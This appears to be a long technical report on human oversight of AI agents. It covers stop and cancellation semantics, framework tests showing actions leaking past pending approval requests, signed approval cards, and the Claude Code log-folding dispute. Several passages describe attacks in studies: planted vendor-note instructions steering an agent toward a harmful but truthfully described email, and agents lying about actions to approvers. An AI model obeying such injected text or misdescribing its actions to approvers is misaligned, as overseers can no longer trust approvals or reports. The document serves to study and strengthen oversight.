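A product has good reason not to stop all work at once, because people start long jobs, close the tab and expect to find the results later. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for web connections, a server must treat a lost connection as a cancellation, so a dropped Wi-Fi signal can end a tool's work just as pressing Stop can. The protocol's extension for long-running jobs avoids this by giving each job an identifier, which the client should save so that it can collect the result even after a crash. A product built this way can keep a job running when the user leaves and cancel it when the user presses Stop.

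Killing a job halfway can also do harm. Suppose the assistant is moving 200 messages to another account by copying each one and then deleting the original. If the harness kills the job at an arbitrary moment, it may leave a half-written copy, or some messages in both accounts. Munirathinam's proposed halt rules let an agent complete only the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state. Here, the agent would finish moving the current message and leave the rest. A harness that moves one message at a time can check for a stop before each one.

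A product that lets work finish after the user presses Stop should show "Stopping" until every tool and helper has ended. The harness can then change the label to "Stopped" and add anything that happened in between, such as "15 messages deleted after you pressed Stop". If a server never confirms the outcome, the label should be "Stop requested; one deletion may still go through". If the button only prevents further steps, "Stop after this step" describes it better than "Stop".

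## Whether a pending approval request really holds the action

Unlike Stop, which is for an action that has already begun, an approval request is supposed to come before the action. When the inbox assistant shows "Permanently delete 15 messages?" with Allow and Reject buttons, the user expects the messages to stay put until they press one. The most detailed test of that expectation is *Stop Means Stop*, by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan. Together with later work, it suggests that a properly placed request usually holds the action it names, but often fails to hold other actions the model requested at the same time.

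### What people take a pause to mean

Khan sets out four rules that an operator would expect a framework to keep:

1. While a request is pending, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. An action that the user rejects never takes effect.
3. When work resumes after an answer, no action takes effect twice.
4. Once the caller (the user, or the program that started the run) has seen a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

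The rules apply at the commit point, so a tool may prepare a deletion while approval is pending but may not carry it out.

No framework explicitly promises all this. Khan infers it from the features' names and their makers' descriptions. LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework, tells developers they can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", where the graph is the whole workflow. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a way to "pause agent execution until a person approves or rejects sensitive tool calls". An article for practitioners on DZone describes one such pause with the words "Nothing happens until a decision is made". A developer who believes that will put "Waiting for your approval" on the screen without checking what else is running.

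Khan didn't survey any users, so the four rules are based on wording and on a LangGraph maintainer's own report of the gap. Some designers also want the opposite, and *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) presents it as an advantage that an agent can work on other tasks while a request is pending, because one risky operation then can't hold up the whole session. Khan therefore describes the failures as a mismatch between what operators expect and what frameworks do, and leaves the maintainers to decide which ones are bugs.

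### How an action gets past a pending request

A model can request several tool calls in one reply, and many frameworks run them in parallel to save time. Suppose the assistant's model requests two calls, one to delete 15 messages and one to email a mailing list to unsubscribe, and the developer requires approval only for deletions.

1. The harness starts both calls as one step, each on its own branch.
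2. The deletion's branch reaches the approval request and pauses.
3. The email's branch has nothing to wait for, so it hands the email to the mail server, which accepts it. The email has passed its commit point.
4. The step ends with one branch finished and the other paused. Only now can the harness pass on an answer from the user.
5. The user, who has been looking at "Waiting for your approval", presses Reject. The messages are safe, but the email has gone.

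Answering faster would not stop the email, because it goes out before any answer can reach the framework. Khan tried five pause lengths from zero to two seconds on LangGraph, 20 times each, and the second action ran every time. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

If the screen shows only "Waiting for your approval", the user will conclude that everything is waiting, when only the deletion is. "Deletion waiting for your answer; unsubscribe email sent" would be accurate and would not slow the run.

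### Results on six frameworks

Khan tested the frameworks with the smallest workflow that could show each failure, using ordinary functions in place of the model and its tools to avoid a model's unpredictability. Each action wrote a line to a log at its commit point. Khan defined failure in advance, so each test had a yes-or-no answer, and the answers were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

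Five of the six frameworks can request approval before an action runs, and all five let a second action through while the request was pending. The five represent four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. The test did not cover the sixth, CrewAI, because the feature Khan examined requests feedback only after the tool has run.

| Framework | Second action runs while the request is pending | Action repeats on resuming | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after a reported timeout |
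|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Does not apply | No result | Yes | No, but it lands before a late report |

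Hand-built tests might use an unusual arrangement, so Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, one approval request and one to three actions with effects. All 577 effects in the same step as the request occurred before the approval decision. None of the 331 effects on parallel branches in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the request on its own path.

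The failure on LangGraph is therefore narrow and predictable. The framework finishes its current step and then stops, so an action placed after the request, as LangChain advises, waits for approval. The risk is that a consequential action runs alongside the request instead of after it, or that nobody thought to require approval for a second consequential action.

### An approval that repeats earlier work

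When the user answers an approval request, LangGraph restarts the part of the workflow that contains the request. Suppose a developer writes one function that emails a colleague a list of old messages and then asks the user for permission to delete them. When the user presses Allow, the function starts again and the colleague gets a second copy of the email. Nothing on the screen indicated that pressing Allow would resend it.

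LangChain documents this restart and tells developers that anything placed before the request should be safe to repeat. The restart occurred in all 1,000 random workflows. LlamaIndex and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks passed the test because they keep a record of finished work and don't redo it.

Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows that records the result of each completed action. It carried out an action only once, even when Khan forced it to replay its whole history after the pause. But it let a second action through while a request was pending, and it produced late effects after cancellations and timeouts. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that it prevents these problems, so Khan doesn't count them as broken expectations. They show that reliably recording completed actions doesn't ensure that a pause holds back other actions.

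### Late effects after a cancellation or a timeout

A Python program can cancel a task that regularly hands control back to it, but not a tool that occupies a separate thread until it finishes. When Khan cancelled runs while such a tool was working, all five Python frameworks reported the cancellation, but the tool still took effect afterwards. The same tool stopped cleanly in LangGraph and in Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks when Khan wrote it to hand control back regularly. Even that version failed to stop in LangGraph.js, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a task of this kind once it has started.

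Two tools in one product can respond differently to the same Stop button, depending on how their developers wrote them. The user can't see which kind is running.

A timeout can leave a tool running in the same way, but the message on the screen is more likely to cause a second mistake. A user who sees "Timed out" may try again, and if the first attempt still goes through, a customer may pay twice.

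The frameworks differ most on this test. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside, and the action still took effect after the timeout. LlamaIndex passed. CrewAI has a time limit but reported the timeout only after the work had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline for an action that happened anyway. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow its time limit to be set on a tool that it can't interrupt, so the developer finds out about the problem while building the product. This is less convenient, but it shows that a framework can avoid offering a time limit it can't enforce.

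### How often models trigger the main failure

The main failure can happen only when a model requests a consequential tool and a harmless lookup in the same reply. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two lookup tools, and ran each about 100 times per model. Among runs that used the consequential tool, GPT-4o combined it with a lookup 14% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 2%. DeepSeek V4 Flash never did. The rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of a cleanup task but hardly ever in a transfer task, while Claude showed the reverse pattern.

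Khan then connected live models to the real LangGraph framework, using three tasks that had produced the combination often. Each model had 300 runs.

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause | The same runs with Khan's external gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
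| Total | 215 of 1,200 | 0 of 1,200 |

The total of 215 is weaker evidence about ordinary products than it seems. Whenever a model combined the consequential call with a lookup, the test ran a fixed workflow that had the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other. Every such combination led to a failure, as expected from the earlier tests. The 18% therefore measures how often four models combined calls on three tasks chosen for that purpose. If a developer had put the request before the consequential call, the harmless lookup would have run during the pause and the consequential action would have waited.

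Results were less worrying on tasks that Khan did not write, from a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service. GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. Of 431 replies with tool calls, 71 contained a consequential call, and none of those 71 also contained a lookup. However, 9 of GPT-4o's 52 replies with a consequential call contained two or more, while none of Claude's did. This is more dangerous than mixing a consequential call with a lookup, because a decision about one consequential call doesn't settle the other.

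The type of task seems to matter a lot. When Khan wrote five jobs that each needed two separate consequential actions, such as releasing software and notifying the team, GPT-4o asked for both in one reply in all 500 runs. In the customer service benchmark, the reference solutions to 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks also require at least two consequential actions. Models newer than GPT-4o may combine calls more or less often, but the six-framework results don't depend on the model.

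Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports from other people of related failures. Six were about repeated work, two about work that continued after a cancellation, and five about parallel approval requests that the framework handled wrongly. None came from a user whose second action had taken effect while they were deciding. Khan suggests that such users might never notice, or might blame the tool. That would explain the lack of reports, but it isn't evidence that the main failure has harmed anyone.

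### What happens to the action the user rejects

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tracked the action named in the approval request rather than the other actions around it. They tested three newer models (GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5) on 100 retail cases each, running each case once with an approval and once with a rejection. None of the 300 rejected actions took place. They also tested a later version of CrewAI than Khan did, using a different feature from the one Khan tested. This feature attaches the request to a step in a workflow, and all 672 rejections stopped the action.

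The same tests also found the opposite fault. CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions because, after certain pauses, it recorded the approval but never returned to the waiting step. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved order cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in a single response. A user who has pressed Allow and seen the request disappear will assume that both orders are cancelled, and may not find out that one wasn't until the parcel arrives.

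In n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, four of the 59 published workflows that Deng and colleagues could compare carried out the action after a rejection. Three never checked the answer, and they sent a reply to a customer, ordered a video and published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection route but then recorded the status as "Approved". The researchers chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so four in 59 is not an estimate for n8n as a whole. But all four would pass an inspection that looked only for an approval step, so finding the fault requires pressing Reject and seeing what happens.

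An approved action can also run after the user has withdrawn approval. In Agno, another framework, the researchers approved a bank transfer, then sent a message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. In all four test cases with each model, the framework carried out the old transfer before it processed the message. A user would see the withdrawal on the screen before the money moved.

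### Three ways to handle the rest of the step

Khan argues that a framework has only three options when a request is pending and another action in the same step could have an effect. The argument has two assumptions. Actions in one step can run at the same time and commit independently, and a request pauses only its own branch, with no answer possible until the step has handed back control. At least one of these must then be true:

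- **The actions run in sequence.** Every action with an effect waits until the user has answered.
- **The second action leaks.** It commits during the pause.
- **The actions pass through an admission point.** Each one needs permission from a component that knows which requests are pending and that the step's own schedule does not control.

The proof starts from the two assumptions, which allow the second action to reach its commit point before the user answers. If nothing delays the action, it leaks. If the step's own schedule delays it, the two actions run in sequence. Anything else that delays it is an admission point.

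This is more a way of sorting designs than a discovery about them, and it doesn't establish which design is best or whether the admission point should be part of the framework. But it does rule out the shortcut of running everything at once, pausing one branch and trusting the ordinary scheduler to protect the others.

Approval and execution can run in sequence. By default, an add-on for LangChain's agents requests approval for every call that needs review before any tool call from that reply runs. Khan's LangGraph result therefore doesn't apply to an agent that uses the add-on in this way. Microsoft's *ToolApprovalRequestContent.cs*, part of its .NET library, also allows for a call that needs no confirmation but still requires a response. The drawback of running in sequence is that a harmless lookup may have to wait for an absent reviewer to return.

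LangChain is moving away from this default. For new agents, it recommends a newer mode that it plans to make standard, in which each call that needs review has its own request and the other calls run right away. Its documentation warns that in this mode, when a program submits a batch of answers and one is invalid, the tools covered by the valid answers may run even though their requests are still listed as waiting. Answering such a request again makes its tool run again. The documentation also warns that a rule for deciding which calls need review runs again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires review, the tool runs and "the reviewer's answer is ignored, even a reject".

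### An admission point outside the framework

Khan built an admission point called SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. The tool sends the name of the run and a label for the action, which has to stay the same if the framework repeats the action. SoundGate then goes through its checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the repeat.
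3. If the user has rejected this action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until the user decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

SoundGate lets a tool that is still running after a cancellation keep computing, but blocks it from sending the email. In Khan's tests, SoundGate prevented every failure found in the six frameworks. It also let legitimate work through, releasing all 20 actions that changed something in 20 customer service conversations, with a median delay of about one millisecond.

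The guarantee holds only if every tool requests a release from SoundGate and waits for it before acting. The request code is about 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to find every tool that needs it. If the developer misses one, its actions go ahead and nobody gets a warning. Khan's answer is to have the operating system block all network traffic from the tools except to SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly. Tools that change local files need further restrictions.

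SoundGate also holds only actions that the developer has marked as needing approval. It would let the inbox assistant's unsubscribe email go out during the pause unless the developer had marked emails too. Failures dropped from 215 to none with the gate, but the gate also put a request in front of the consequential action, which had none without it. A correctly placed request inside the framework could probably have achieved much of the same improvement. The gate has a clearer advantage with repeated and late effects, which a well-placed request does not prevent.

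Some actions have more than one commit point. For example, a shop may first reserve money on a customer's card and then collect it. SoundGate can request approval for each stage, but if the user approves the reservation and rejects the collection, the money stays reserved until something else releases it. If SoundGate stops working, every action that depends on it stops too, which for a permanent deletion is safer than letting it go ahead without approval.

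*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related design. Just before an outside action runs, a component that holds the credentials for it compares the recorded decision with the item under review, the policy version and the path the workflow took. If no other component has those credentials, a forgotten tool can't take the action, which would meet SoundGate's condition in a different way. The evidence so far comes from made-up workflow plans and replays of 271,035 recorded runs, so it doesn't show how the design performs when a live agent is waiting for an answer.

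## Whether the approval request describes what will run

Even when the harness holds an action until the user answers, the user depends on the wording of the request to know what they are approving. Their approval is informed only if the harness generates the request from the exact action that then runs. The description must match the action, and the action must not change after the user answers.

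Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, a design for browsers that an agent operates, put the problem into symbols. Let θ(a) be the true parameters of an action a, such as its target, recipient and amount, and let σ be the description the user reads. Many current requests compute

σ = f(ℓ, m),

where ℓ is a label taken from the web page and m is text written by the model. Neither has to agree with θ(a), so a harmful action can carry a harmless description. They propose

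σ = g(θ(a), I)

instead, where I is the user's own instruction. Including I lets the harness point out, for example, a recipient the user never named.

### One deletion, three requests

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to free up disk space. The model requests the call `delete_folder(path="/home/ana/Photos/2019", recursive=true)`, which would delete the folder and everything inside it, and describes the call as "Clean up old files". The description is technically true, since photos from 2019 are old, but Ana may think it refers to temporary files.

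| Who words the request | What Ana reads | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The model | "Clean up old files?" | Which files, and how many |
| The harness, from the call | "Delete the folder /home/ana/Photos/2019 and everything in it?" | Whether the same call will run after she answers |
| A separate gateway, from the call, which her phone then signs | "DELETE /home/ana/Photos/2019", every argument, and "Clean up old files" in a box marked untrusted | Whether the folder's contents will change before the deletion |

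Many products combine the first two designs. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a request with the description "Run the test suite" above the exact command, `npm test`. Such a description can come from a field in the command tool. In a third-party code library on docs.rs, the tool has a field for a description of 5 to 10 words alongside the command. A Codex request can include the command, the folder it runs in and a reason, according to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*. Joshi warns that a dangerous command can come with a calmly worded reason, and recommends putting the harness's own warning above the agent's words.

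An accurate description of the call can still leave out its effect. `npm test` runs whatever the project's settings define as its test, which could include deleting files. In a browser, a button labeled "Save draft" might submit a money transfer. Irshad and colleagues therefore read the destination, recipient and amount from the form behind the button. OpenAI similarly tells developers to show the destination in requests for network access and not to rely on the command as a preview.

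*Shall We Approve?* (2026) takes this further for coding agents by giving a model that acts as approver both the command and a report of its effects, including anything the command sets up to run later. If the approver allows the command, the system keeps the state the command has already produced. This works for changes to files, which a harness can hold in a separate copy, but not for an email, which has already been sent by the time anyone can report its effect.

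Sometimes the harness cannot work out what a call will do. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a proposal by Weng that the request show every security-relevant fact a program can reliably extract, and mark an action as uninspectable or high-risk when the harness cannot classify it. Claude Code similarly asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command, instead of treating the command as read-only.

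The system needs a separate check that what runs is what the user approved. In Irshad and colleagues' browser, the harness rereads the recipient and amount at the moment of sending and aborts if either differs from the approved value. Irshad and colleagues tested the whole design on 24 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without it, depending on the model, and never with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. A program stood in for the user, so these results show that the approval card contained the right information, but not that people would read it.

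### How a signed approval works

European payment rules require the code that approves an online payment to depend on the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the same idea to every argument of a tool call. Their design, Agent Step-Up, has a gateway on a separate machine, which every consequential call must pass through, and a passkey, which is a signing key on the user's phone. Ana's deletion would go as follows:

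1. The agent sends the call to the gateway.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, Δ, which records the tool, every argument and its type, all the targets, the session and an expiry time. It refuses any argument that the tool does not define.
3. It computes a fingerprint, h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)). JCS is a fixed way of writing out data, so the same Δ always gives the same h, and changing any argument gives a different one.
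4. Its policy requires approval for deletions, so it stores Δ and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. Ana opens the approval page, which the gateway sends straight to her phone. The card on it comes from Δ.
6. When she approves, the phone signs a message containing h, the reference number and a random number used only once.
7. The gateway checks the signature against Ana's public key and keeps it as a receipt.
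8. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored Δ. If the agent sends new arguments with a different fingerprint, nothing runs.

The card's title lists every recipient, account and path that the call affects, so an extra recipient is not hidden among the minor arguments. Invisible characters appear as visible codes, and the card flags any value it has shortened. Argument names chosen by the agent stay in their own section so that users don't mistake them for the gateway's labels. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box.

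The signature covers the call but not the contents of the folder. If another program saves a photo there while Ana is reading, the deletion removes that photo too. To prevent this, the gateway would have to include a list of the files in Δ and check it again before deleting.

Specialists in digital signatures call the principle behind this design "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS), and it is much older than AI agents. Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang (1999), in *Providing authentication to messages signed with a smart card in hostile environments*, looked for a way to sign data with a card attached to a computer that the signer could not trust. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, called the phrase "intrinsically wrong" because a signer sees only a rendering of the document and never the bits that the device signs. As a first requirement,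 they wanted the display and the signing device to receive exactly the same bits. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, offered a method for ensuring that what is displayed matches what is signed, but it works directly only on plain ASCII text.

Agent Step-Up still has this gap. The phone's signing hardware does not display what it signs, so Ana depends on the approval page to show the right card. Kodathala and colleagues verified with an automated proof checker that only an approved action can run, under three assumptions: the page shows the right card, the user decides from the trusted part of the card, and only the phone's owner can register a key. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, the checker found an attack.

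### What ten agent runtimes do

Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten runtimes, the software kits that developers use to run agents. They tested nine and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One runtime has no built-in approval mechanism and two have more than one, so the denominators in the results vary.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the approved action run unchanged? | Yes for 3 of 8 mechanisms, partly for 1, no for 4 |
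| Can one approval run an action twice? | Yes for 5 of 7, if someone restores an earlier saved state |
| Does anything limit the number of requests in one run? | No for 7 of 7 |
| Does the runtime produce a signed record that an outsider could check? | No for all 9 with approvals, judging from their interfaces |

OpenAI's Agents SDK, the Model Context Protocol's Python kit and the code approval in Microsoft's AutoGen passed the first question. In the four systems that failed, another part of the system could change the arguments after the user had approved them. Google's kit rejected all five mismatched confirmations the researchers sent it, but anyone who could edit its stored sessions could still change an action.

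A runtime can pass this test and still show the user a useless approval request. In a separate test of the Model Context Protocol's kit, payments of 10 and 10,000 to two different accounts produced identical approval requests, because the kit forwards whatever text the tool's server supplies. The protocol already directs sensitive requests to a different mode.

These results are for the mechanisms in their default form, and a careful developer can fix several of the gaps. The researchers did not test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

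### What an accurate card changes

Some products let a model approve actions in place of a person, so Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. In one harmful request, the user had asked the agent to email a report to the boss, and the agent added a blind copy to someone else. All 15 models approved it when they saw only the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card built from the call. Across the harmful requests, the models refused 30% when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card.

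They also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the card, but none when shown the description. Most of those refusals cited placeholder text that the researchers had put in the messages. Excluding those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. Real cards could also lead to needless refusals when they show something harmless that looks odd.

No people took part, and the results for simulated approvers depend on how the researchers programmed them. When the agent lied about its action, 54% of attacks got past a simulated approver that saw only the agent's description, and 3% got past one that compared the full card with the task. The card made no difference to an approver programmed to believe the agent's text whenever it was visible, until the researchers removed that text. The language models made almost the same decisions with and without the agent's text.

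The phone itself added nothing measurable. A card built from the call and shown on the agent's own machine did as well as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because of an option to allow similar actions in future. None of the tests involved tampering with that machine's display, the case the phone is meant to handle. A deployer who trusts the display can get most of the benefit by building the request from the call and running exactly that call. The signature is worth adding when someone else may later need proof of what the user approved.

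### When every request is true

A user can read an accurate description of each action and still not see what the actions do together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note make the agent fill a file called `report.csv` with the individual invoice entries instead of the totals. The agent then requests approval to email that file to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient in the request are all correct, and a signature would preserve them.

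The proposed alternative keeps a record of what the agent did, independent of the agent's own account. For each file the agent writes, the record lists everything used to make it. The approval request shows the user's original instruction, the exact action, and one sentence about the combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The user can open the recorded steps behind that sentence.

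The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
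| With the user's instruction and a log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The table may exaggerate this gain, because the first two interfaces left out the original instruction, which a real user would at least partly remember. The last two interfaces present the same facts and differ only in whether they state the combined effect. After statistical adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with that statement, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the study does not establish that the statement helps. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of these two interfaces.

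The sentence's accuracy also depends on the record behind it. In a separate test without people, the monitoring program caught 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven, and reported the other six as unknown. When the researchers let it block actions by itself, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with another, while each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks. A deployer could let the program block clear violations and ask the user about actions it reports as unknown, stating on the request what evidence is missing.

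### Can most people read an exact description?

Ana may not know what `recursive=true` means, and a shell command would be even harder to understand. If users can't understand an exact description, reading it is wasted effort and may encourage them to approve requests out of habit. But the volunteers who also saw the exact arguments answered 68% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57% for those who didn't, and approved 14 fewer harmful requests. They still approved 52 of 120, and with only 20 people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

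One answer is to state the consequences first, in plain words, and put the exact call behind a button. Ana's request could read "Delete the folder Photos/2019 and all 1,204 files in it. You cannot undo this." People who can read commands seem to want this too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it.

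The harness has to write the plain sentence, because if the model translates the call, Ana is again reading the model's description. For a known tool such as `delete_folder`, the harness can fill in a fixed sentence and count the files itself. It has no such sentence for an arbitrary command, so it should show the command with a notice that it cannot predict the effect.

Shortening the request can also make attacks harder to catch. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, 20% of attacks got through when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card, because some of the harm was in details the shorter card left out. Ana will open the exact call only if the first line gives her a reason to, so that line has to include every target and whether she can undo the action. Similarly, Claude Code offers its "don't ask again" option only when the request can show everything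 the option would allow.

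## Tool calls the user does not see

Harnesses ask the user to approve some actions and run the rest without asking. The user learns about those from the display, or not at all. The inbox assistant's display may show 200 reads as one line. Its harness may move a slow export to the background, or leave the receipts to a helper agent. The whole job may start on a schedule at three in the morning. The assistant may also save a note for itself, such as "newsletters are unimportant", that changes how it sorts mail next month. Claude Code has a similar feature for each of these, and its release notes record how several of them went wrong.

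### The Claude Code dispute of February 2026

Claude Code used to list every file it read, with the number of lines. Version 2.1.20, released on January 27, 2026, replaced the list with a line such as "Read 3 files" and moved the file names behind a keyboard toggle, according to Sawers (2026), in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, an article for the developer-tools company Tessl. It also shortened search entries to "Searched for 1 pattern". Anthropic's (2026) notes for that version mentioned only that the collapsed lines would use the present tense during a read and the past tense afterwards, and did not warn users that the names would be hidden.

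A developer writing as Yoshi objected in a blog post titled "Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down", and the argument spread to the forum Hacker News. One user there had often spotted Claude reading the wrong files, interrupted it and supplied the missing context, which saved thousands of tokens. Another user, a chief technology officer with a large code base, said that files containing the word "payment" might belong to an unrelated part of the business. The officer saw Claude make this kind of mistake at least once a day, and wanted to see the file names in the first three seconds before switching to another task. A third user suggested that Claude Code "may as well just show a spinner", and asked what anyone could do with only the number of files.

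In Boris Cherny's thread, a user who relies on a screen reader objected that they could choose only between "no information" and "all information". Sighted users can skip output they don't need, but a screen reader speaks every line in sequence, and the fuller setting also included the model's thinking, helpers' transcripts and whole files.

Cherny, who heads Claude Code, replied under the username bcherny that runs had grown so long that their output overwhelmed people, and that users had complained. The team had tried the new display internally for more than a month, and most users preferred it, but it had "missed the mark" for some. Cherny had therefore changed the existing verbose mode to show file paths without the thinking or the output of hooks, which are scripts that users attach to the harness. Users could now see those details by pressing Ctrl+O. The next release would also remove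 helpers' full output from verbose mode.

Several people replied that they didn't want verbose mode, although it now did roughly what they were asking for. The old name put them off, and Cherny conceded that "we probably should have renamed it".

On February 17, Anthropic changed the collapsed line again to show the current file or search pattern beneath it while the work is in progress. The names still disappeared once the work finished, according to *show file in collapsed read*, the page for an unofficial patch that restores them. The patch lists up to three files, or the last one and "+ N more". Another developer built claude-devtools, which reconstructs the full list of reads, edits and searches from the logs that Claude Code keeps on the user's computer. Both tools were possible because the harness still had the information but no longer displayed it.

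### The arguments for folding and for showing

Cherny's case for folding has four premises:

1. Models work alone for much longer than they did. When Claude Code first came out, it ran for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. A year later it often ran for minutes, hours or days.
2. Longer runs contain more tool calls, and a terminal has little space, a single font size and sometimes slow drawing.
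3. A full log would bury the edits and commands that people want to find.
4. The details remain available, so a short default costs little.

Commenters disputed the part about slow terminals, but people can't read thousands of lines no matter how fast they appear. The third premise is a good reason to shorten the log, though not necessarily by removing file names. One commenter pointed out that "Read foo.cpp and bar.h" takes almost the same space as "Read 2 files", and suggested folding only long lists. Cherny gave no figures for the claim that most users preferred the new display. Another commenter doubted that Anthropic could know this, because a company can record what people type but needs a user study to find out what they read.

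The case for showing the names runs as follows:

1. A model begins by choosing what to read, and a bad choice there misdirects the work that follows.
2. Someone who knows the project can recognize a bad choice from the file names within seconds.
3. Interrupting at that point saves the time and money that the wrong work would have cost.
4. "Read 3 files" looks the same after a good start and a bad one, so a user who sees only that line has no reason to expand it.

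The evidence for the first three premises comes from people who cared enough to post, so it doesn't show how many users steer Claude this way. At least one heavy user in the thread didn't miss the names. The fourth premise follows from what the line contains, so it doesn't need a survey. It is also the best answer to Cherny's fourth premise, because a log that is one key press away helps only if something prompts the user to press the key.

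Both arguments can hold because they apply to different stages of a run. File names are most useful at the start, when the user is still watching and can easily correct the system. Three hours later, few people would check the four-hundredth name, so a count is enough. Showing the current file during a read works in the first stage if the user is looking at that moment. Someone who looks back five seconds late sees only the count, so keeping a few names on the finished line seems worth the space.

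### When a folded log is faithful

A folded log is faithful if its summary line is true and the log is complete when the user opens it. "Read 3 files" is true if Claude read three files, but it can still be inadequate for a user who is steering the work, because their next decision depends on whether Claude read the right files. The same line may be enough for someone who only reviews the finished code.

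The second condition held less well, because the details were hardest to reach in long sessions, which were the reason for folding them. After the change, one user found that Ctrl+O showed details for only the last four messages, and that seeing the rest required a second shortcut. Cherny explained that Ctrl+O used to show everything, but drawing so much text made slow terminals stutter, and promised to raise the limit. In March, Anthropic fixed a fault that made the same shortcut freeze for many seconds in long sessions with many edits.

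Folding steps into a group can also hide text meant for the user. Joshi lists a case in which the first reply of a chat gets folded into a group of steps when the next turn ends. Grouping only the steps between two pieces of text avoids this, because the text stays on screen. This takes more rows, but users don't have to open a list of file reads to find an answer.

In April, Anthropic also turned off summaries of the model's thinking by default in interactive sessions, with a setting to restore them. Cherny explained that most people don't look at the thinking and that skipping the summaries makes Claude Code faster. But in the February thread, one user had described stepping in after reading that Claude needed to look up several things and seeing that it failed to do so. In August, Anthropic's extension for the code editor VS Code gained an optional Focus view, which collapses a whole turn's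 tool activity into one row. That row still has to mention any deletion it covers.

Since March, Claude Code has always shown a notice when it falls back to a different model, which it previously did only in verbose mode. This is a sensible exception to folding, because a user may well want to stop or check the work more carefully after the switch.

### Work moved to the background

Some tool calls take so long that waiting for them would block everything else. A harness can kill a slow command at a time limit, which loses the work, or move it to the background so the conversation can continue. In Claude Code, users can press Ctrl+B to move a command to the background, but the harness also does this automatically.

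According to Anthropic's notes for November 2026, a background helper moves a shell command to the background after three minutes to save money. The model provider keeps a temporary copy of the conversation that makes the next request cheaper, and that copy could expire while the helper waits. When an outside tool server runs a call as a long job, Claude Code moves the call to the background immediately and gives the model the result when it arrives. A setting makes Claude Code wait instead.

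The harness can then hold the turn open, but Joshi warns that the user may see "working" for an hour without knowing why. The common alternative is to end the turn and start a new one when the command finishes. This lets the user type while the command runs, but they may mistake the end of the turn for the end of the job. Displaying "Turn finished; one command still running" would prevent that mistake.

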